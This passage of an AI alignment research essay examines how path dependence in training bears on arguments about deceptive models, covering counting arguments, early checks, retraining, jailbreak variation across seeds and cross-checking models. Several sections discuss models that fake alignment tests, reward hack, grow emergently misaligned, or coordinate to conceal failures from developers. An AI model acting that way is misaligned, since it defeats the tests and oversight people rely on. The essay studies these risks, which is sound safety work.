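Grokking also depends on the training procedure. A listener reported that it disappears when researchers switch off weight decay, and Hubinger agreed that weight decay was mostly responsible for it. He suggested that weight decay might bring out a preference for simplicity already built into the architecture. But he thought it more likely that, without weight decay, the gradient left after a network fits its data is too small to change anything. If so, grokking is evidence for convergence only when some pressure continues after that point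 and training lasts long enough for the pressure to act. A run that passes once through a huge body of text may never reach that point.

Weight decay also does not always push toward the same kind of rule. In Li and colleagues' bracket experiments, which kind it pushed toward depended on the number of layers.

### Gradient descent and random sampling

Hubinger's other evidence came from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They wanted to know how much the choice among solutions owes to gradient descent itself. The alternative is to draw all the weights at random, over and over, and keep only the networks that happen to fit the training set $S$. If $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute the function $f$, the networks that remain compute it with probability

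$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g)}$$

Mingard and colleagues compared this with $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, the probability that training from a random start ends at $f$. In the main experiment, networks learned to tell odd from even using 10,000 handwritten digits. A "function" meant only the list of labels a network gave to 100 test images. They sampled a million trained networks. For the random networks, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact as network width goes to infinity.

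There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images as odd or even. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and their two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random ones. The two probabilities also correlated strongly when the experiments used other optimizers, pictures of clothing or film reviews.

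*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported a similar match on small logical functions, but also possible signs that gradient descent sometimes departs from random sampling.

This is good evidence that a researcher can forecast a lot about training without following it step by step, which is property H on Hebbar and Hubinger's list. It is much weaker evidence that runs end alike, because the match is between two distributions. A few tens of labellings are common, so individual runs often label the test images differently.

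In the one-weight model, gradient descent can match random sampling exactly even though its runs differ. If we draw the weight at random from a distribution symmetric about zero and keep only values that fit the data, half of them are near 1 and half near −1. Gradient descent gives the same split when its starting weights come from the same distribution, but the sign of the starting weight determines each trained model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

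The digit experiment also used ordinary digits as test images, so it measured on-distribution predictions. Agreement within a factor of ten is close on a scale of $10^{30}$ possibilities, but loose for forecasting deception. If random sampling produced a deceptive model 5% of the time, then with an error of that size, training could produce one anywhere from 0.5% to 50% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the match depends on the learning rate. Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, a theoretical version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. It missed many fairly common labellings, and those it produced made up only 65.8% of the results of ordinary training. The researchers suggested the tiny steps as a possible cause.

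Later experiments by Das and colleagues support the same conclusion. The scale of the initial weights had a large effect on accuracy at a low learning rate and none under a well-tuned training recipe. In a simple ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight enlarges the outputs but never changes their sign, so random sampling would give the same odd-or-even labels at any scale. Real image classifiers are more complicated, but such a large effect suggests that gradient descent with small steps can give very different results from random sampling.

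### Counting deceptive models

The low version's last premise has attracted the most criticism. Hubinger supports it partly with a counting argument. He says there is only one way to be Jesus, but several ways to be Luther and a huge number of ways to be Pascal, since a Pascal can care about anything. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, and no strong reason to expect a Y, the draw will probably be an X.

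*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answered the counting argument with a parody, in which neural networks should always memorize their training data because far more functions memorize it than generalize from it. The paper's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, which gives $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ possible functions. Almost all of the functions that fit the 992 examples are useless on the rest, yet the network generalized. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data, which shows that such solutions exist even though ordinary training avoids them.

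Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their essay directly criticised Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, but in the comments they quoted Hubinger's talk as another example.

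Hubinger replied that one should count algorithms, including every way of writing each one, rather than functions. Suppose all programs are 100 bits long, and a rule that fits a straight line needs 20 of them. The other 80 bits can be anything, so $2^{80}$ programs compute the line. A program that memorizes the points and does something arbitrary elsewhere might need 60 bits, which leaves $2^{40}$ versions of it. Even with $2^{30}$ different arbitrary behaviours, there are only $2^{70}$ memorizing programs, and the programs that compute the line outnumber them by a factor of about 1,000. With this way of counting, the argument predicts that networks generalize.

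This answers the parody, but it also changes the argument for deception. A critic pointed out that if every way of writing an algorithm counts, there can't be only one internally aligned model. Hubinger said the talk had presented the idea at a very high level. Anyone making the corrected argument has to weigh how many deceptive aims there are against how long a specification each one needs.

Suppose an honest aim takes 20 bits to specify and there are 1,000 deceptive aims that take 30 bits each. Each deceptive aim then has about a thousandth of the honest aim's weight, and together they have about the same weight as the honest one. If training samples solutions in proportion to weight, about half of all runs are deceptive, whereas none are if it always finds the simplest solution. The number of deceptive aims therefore matters under sampling, but sampling is inconsistent with the low-path-dependence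 argument's premise that all runs end with the same kind of objective.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model stores its goal in a separate place. They expect training to produce many context-dependent habits, and they regard a "goal" as an observer's summary of the resulting behaviour. On that view, comparing the lengths of goals is a mistake, because no part of the network stores one. The objection is weaker against an argument about behaviour, since a model could still behave well in training and differently afterwards.

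In a later discussion of the essay, one reader returned to CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. The agent learned none of the many strange aims that would also have fit those levels. Another reader replied that this agent couldn't scheme. If a model can scheme, almost any long-term aim is compatible with almost any training data, because the best way to pursue that aim is to give the right answers for now. More varied training would then rule out far fewer aims than it did in CoinRun.

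The two sides came closest to agreeing on what a sound argument would look like. Hubinger said he would happily count settings of a real network's weights, but thought researchers understood them too poorly. One of the essay's authors proposed using the Gaussian-process theory of neural networks, which Mingard and colleagues also used, and challenged Hubinger to produce a counting argument from it. Hubinger said he liked exactly that kind of argument, but that it was hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. Mingard and colleagues could define each outcome as a list of 100 labels, but to repeat their calculation for deception, someone would first have to say which settings of the weights make a network deceptive.

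## What arguments about early checks, early interventions and retraining require

Path dependence also matters for practical decisions, such as when to test a model and whether to retrain it after a bad result. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes high path dependence as good for early tests and interventions but bad for consistency between laboratories. A single scale of path dependence can't settle these decisions, because each depends on a different pairing.

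### Checking a model partway through training

Suppose researchers can confirm that a model answers honestly, but only while it is below a certain level of ability. They check it midway through training and then train it further. To conclude that the finished model is honest, they need to assume that the model was honest when they checked it and that it stayed honest through the rest of training. The second assumption is within-run persistence of honesty. They don't need to know whether other runs would have turned out differently.

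The persistence only has to hold in one direction. A model that passes midway must still be honest at the end. If models that fail midway often recover, the check discards some runs that would have ended honest, but this doesn't make it accept a dishonest one.

Strong dependence on the seed is not enough to make the argument work. A late change in training could determine anew whether each run is honest, as in the earlier example of networks that settle again on colour or shape. The outcome would then depend heavily on the seed, but passing the check would not help predict whether the finished model is honest. Hebbar and Hubinger worried that general-purpose circuits developing late in training could cause such a change.

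There is still good reason to check early, because a weak model may be unable to fake a test that a stronger one could fake easily, as the Alignment Forum post *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out.

There is little direct evidence on whether early differences between training runs persist. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports results for a model fine-tuned on insecure code, which can cause misbehavior on unrelated questions. Three seeds gave misaligned answers 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% of the time at step 180, and 5.25%, 4.25% and 2.25% at step 375. The worst seed stayed the worst, and the other two changed places. But the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily (the worst seed's runs from 0% to 15% at step 375), so these figures can't show whether the early ranking was more than noise.

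Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment usually grows as the loss on the fine-tuning data falls. A check halfway through fine-tuning would therefore tend to underestimate the final misalignment. A developer who had seen the same growth in several complete runs could correct for this, but the correction would rely on different runs following similar courses (between-run consistency) rather than on persistence.

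In the honesty example, the researchers check early because they can't check the finished model, so they can't measure persistence on that model either. They would have to measure it on smaller models and assume the result holds for the larger one.

### Shaping a model early

A developer who adds special examples early in training to improve the final model assumes that this temporary change has a lasting effect on off-distribution behaviour or on the learned objective. The developer also has to know whether that effect makes the model better or worse.

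Sensitivity alone doesn't provide that. Suppose 30% of runs would end with a bad objective, and consider three interventions.

| Effect of the intervention | Good runs that turn bad | Bad runs that turn good | Runs changed | Bad runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides each result afresh at random | 21% | 21% | 42% | 30% |
| Pushes toward a good objective | 0% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Pushes toward a bad objective | 25% | 0% | 25% | 55% |

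(All percentages are shares of all runs.) Sensitivity is the expected distance between a run and its altered copy, while steerability is an average effect whose sign the developer knows in advance. Training is most sensitive to the intervention in the top row, but that intervention does no good. The other two interventions change fewer runs, but the developer can use them to steer training.

Jordan's image classifiers were sensitive to a tiny change in one starting weight, but nobody could use that change to choose which predictions would change. A developer could try many such changes and keep the best finished model, but that is a way of retraining, and each attempt requires a full training run.

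An intervention can also increase one trait while reducing another. Consistency training encourages a model to give similar outputs to related inputs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven versions of it on 108 models they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. It generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, so a developer needs to know the direction of the effect for each outcome separately. Because the models already misbehaved before this training, the experiment doesn't show which effects of early training last.

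Nor does the direction early on always match the direction at the end, as Tice and colleagues found with documents about misaligned AIs.

It is also difficult to decide when to intervene. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests that a model's values may harden during training, so that early pressure changes them but later pressure only teaches the model to fake the desired ones. That would favor intervening early. Hebbar and Hubinger raise the opposite possibility, that adversarial training in the middle stages might build only "shallow patches" that later training erases. A developer with one full-size run has to settle this on smaller models, then hope that the same timing works better at full size and that the effects last as long.

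### Expecting the same result at another laboratory

One laboratory might train a model, study it carefully and find it aligned, and a second might then follow nearly the same recipe. Expecting the second model to be aligned too requires assuming that the first assessment was right and that the learned objective is stable under small changes to hyperparameters and implementation. The objective must also be stable across seeds, because the second laboratory will in effect use a different one.

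*Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* is a post about how similar future AI systems will be. In the comments, a critic advised always saying what systems are homogeneous *in*. The critic expected systems to share their algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, and thought alignment would depend heavily on that data. The post's author replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning it for a task only specifies which task to do and doesn't change whether the system is aligned.

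Agreement between seeds at the first laboratory is not enough, because varying the seed does not test the effect of changing the schedule. Suppose the data favour a good objective over a bad one by three standard deviations of the seed's effect, as in the earlier example with two rules. Ten runs with different seeds will then almost certainly all learn the good objective. But if a slightly different schedule at the second laboratory cuts the advantage to half a standard deviation, 31% of its runs will learn the bad one.

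Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, looking for a run that stayed better aligned at the same or lower training loss. No schedule gave a sizable improvement, and the apparent differences shrank as they sampled more answers. This is mild evidence, from one dataset, that behaviour is stable across schedules. The stable behaviour here was bad, so consistency between laboratories can spread failures as readily as successes.

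The most detailed evidence on repeated recipes concerns jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with one-billion-weight models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe. They gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared the models by which prompts succeeded most often.

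| What two models share | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The correlations are corrected for sampling noise. Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the pattern of weaknesses almost as much as switching to different data. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. The new models resembled the original and each other barely more than models trained with different seeds did.

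For the overall failure rate, by contrast, the data recipe explained about 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run within a recipe 32%, and the safety-training seed 19%, though all three figures are very uncertain. So a second laboratory might expect its model to fail roughly as often as the first laboratory's, but it can't assume that the same prompts will be dangerous. Neither result is much evidence about objectives, since refusal is only one behaviour.

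Hebbar and Hubinger mention one possible safeguard. If alignment and ability depend on the same details of training, a change to the training process that damages alignment will also damage ability, and the laboratory will notice.

### Retraining with a new seed

When a developer finds that a model has a bad objective, retraining from scratch with a different seed and no other changes can help only if the objective varies with the seed.

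Suppose each run of a recipe has a 30% chance of ending with a bad objective, independently of the other runs. The chance that three runs all end with a bad objective is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. If instead the recipe determines the objective, and there is a 30% chance that this objective is bad, then the chance that all three runs end with a bad objective is 30%. In that case, if the first run ends with a bad objective, the other two will as well.

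Real recipes may fall in between. Let $p$ be the share of a recipe's runs that are bad, which the developer doesn't know. The chance that the next run is bad, given that the first was, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

If $p$, the probability that a run is bad, is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the first run has a 30% chance of being bad. After one bad run, the probability that the next run is bad rises to 43%, and after two it rises to 48%. The probability that the first three runs are all bad is 6.3%.

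Retraining can fix a bad objective only if the objective itself varies between runs. Runs might all learn the same bad objective but differ in which jailbreaks work on them. A test of refusals would then show plenty of variation between seeds, but retraining would still fail.

How much retraining changes a model also depends on which stage the developer repeats. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the same attack template out of 91 worked best on both models in 67% of pairs with different safety-training seeds, compared with 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Repeating only the final stage, which takes less compute, therefore changes the model much less than repeating pretraining.

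All this assumes a test that never errs. With an imperfect one, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model which passes is good:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, another Alignment Forum post, considers a pessimistic case in which only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes ends up with an aligned one half the time. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs 5.6 runs on average. At $10 billion per run, the hypothetical price in *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, that would total $56 billion. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned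 model, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, the developer ends up with an aligned model 2% of the time.

These results require the attempts to be independent. A commenter on the first post raised this as an objection, and the second post also stresses it. The table applies the same 90% test to the 30% example and gives the chance that the first model to pass is bad.

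| Runs the developer can afford | Seeds give independent results | The recipe fixes the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 21.8% |
| No limit | 4.5% | 30% |

If the recipe fixes the objective, a bad recipe produces only bad models, and with enough attempts one of them will pass by luck. Allowing more attempts therefore makes a bad final model more likely, and with no limit the test achieves nothing. The number of failures before the pass is still evidence about whether the model is bad. When the recipe fixes the objective, a model that passes on the second attempt is bad with probability 30%, and one that passes on the fourth is bad with probability 97%. These figures assume that the test's errors are independent across runs. If the same flaw in the test lets all of a recipe's bad models through, the first one passes and the developer never retrains.

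The test's predictive value can also depend on the task. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines networks for which a program can prove that small changes to a picture won't alter the answer. For handwritten digits, the correlation between seeds' scores on one set of pictures and their scores on another was at least 0.966. On the Mars Frost dataset, it fell as low as 0.311. At that level, a seed that scores two standard deviations above average on the first set should score only about 0.6 standard deviations above average on the second.

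Developers might prefer to train against the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is doomed because a misaligned model may need only a small change to pass. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that such training might also make more models aligned, especially early on, and that this gain could outweigh the damage to the test. Each effect changes a different factor on the right side of the formula, so neither post's conclusion holds for every test.

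In practice, developers seldom change only the seed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after the model took unwanted actions. Before restoring limited access, the company built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI later decided, for safety reasons, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Changing the recipe after a failure can work even if every seed gives the same result, because it requires only that the model's objective depend on the recipe.

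### Cross-checking models from separate runs

Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority answer. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), this method delivers its ideal benefit only if the versions fail independently, but programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would give, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

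The argument for having AI models check one another has the same weakness. It assumes that each checker is usually right and that the checkers' errors are at most weakly correlated.

The benefit also depends on how the developer combines the answers. Suppose three models come from the recipe in which 30% of runs are independently bad, and that a good model always reports a problem and a bad one never does. If one report is enough to stop a release, the check fails only when all three models are bad, which happens 2.7% of the time. If the developer requires reports from a majority, it fails when at least two are bad, which happens 21.6% of the time. If the recipe instead fixes the objective, the three models are either all good or all bad, and with a 30% chance that they are all bad, both rules fail 30% of the time.

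For ordinary mistakes, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. If $n$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Their ten open-weight judges compared pairs of answers with an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the figure above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 4.9. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4.

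The formula describes the precision of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right. The three strong judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority, while a mixed panel of eleven, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, reached 91.5%.

Models' errors may overlap because the models are strong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises.

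A new seed adds some independence, but the amount depends on the stage of training. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge to the panel added only as much as 0.11 of an independent judge would.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The paper used five copies of a model, pretrained with different seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 resulting reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Averaging over reward models from different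 pretraining runs gave better results than averaging over fine-tuning runs, but the language models still learned to exploit faults that every reward model shared. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

A second training run can be a poor check on the first even when the two are easy to tell apart. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, knowing which jailbreak prompts worked on a model was always enough to identify its pretraining run among all 75. But the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often still broke a model from another pretraining run on the same data 93% as often. Training was clearly path dependent in which jailbreaks worked, but a second run would have given little protection against the most effective ones.

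Correlations between honest mistakes might also understate the danger. In the discussion of *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the post's author argued that deceptive systems with the same aims could coordinate and wait until they could all act at once. Such systems might reliably correct one another's coding errors and still conceal the one failure the developer cares about.

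### Where the arguments conflict

| Argument | Input | Outcome | Direction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check midway holds for the final model | None; one run at two times | The checked property | Little change for the worse |
| Early shaping lasts | A temporary intervention | Off-distribution behaviour or learned objective | A lasting change in a known direction |
| Another laboratory gets the same result | Small hyperparameter and implementation changes, and the seed | Learned objective | Little change |
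| Retraining fixes a bad model | The seed | Learned objective | Large variation |
| Separate runs can check each other | The seed, or whatever else differs between the runs | Errors on individual inputs | Weak correlation |

The arguments conflict most when one assumes that a recipe will produce the same objective in another laboratory and another assumes that retraining with that recipe could produce a different one. If the recipe fixes the objective, a good model means that a second laboratory's copy will also be good, but retraining cannot fix a bad one. If each run instead has an independent 30% chance of going bad, retraining has a 70% chance of working, but the second laboratory's copy has a 30% chance of going bad even if the first model was good.

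Early checks and early shaping conflict only over timing. The developer must be able to change the property during shaping, and the property must stay stable after the check, so a check made too early may examine a property that is still easy to change. Early shaping can also be compatible with consistency between laboratories, as long as well-chosen interventions change the objective but small differences between two versions of a recipe do not.

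Retraining and cross-checking both benefit from variation between runs, but retraining can make cross-checking less effective. If a developer retrains until several models pass a test and then has them check one another, any bad models among them are ones the test failed to catch. These models are more likely than bad models in general to share flaws that the test misses, so they may also miss those flaws in each other.
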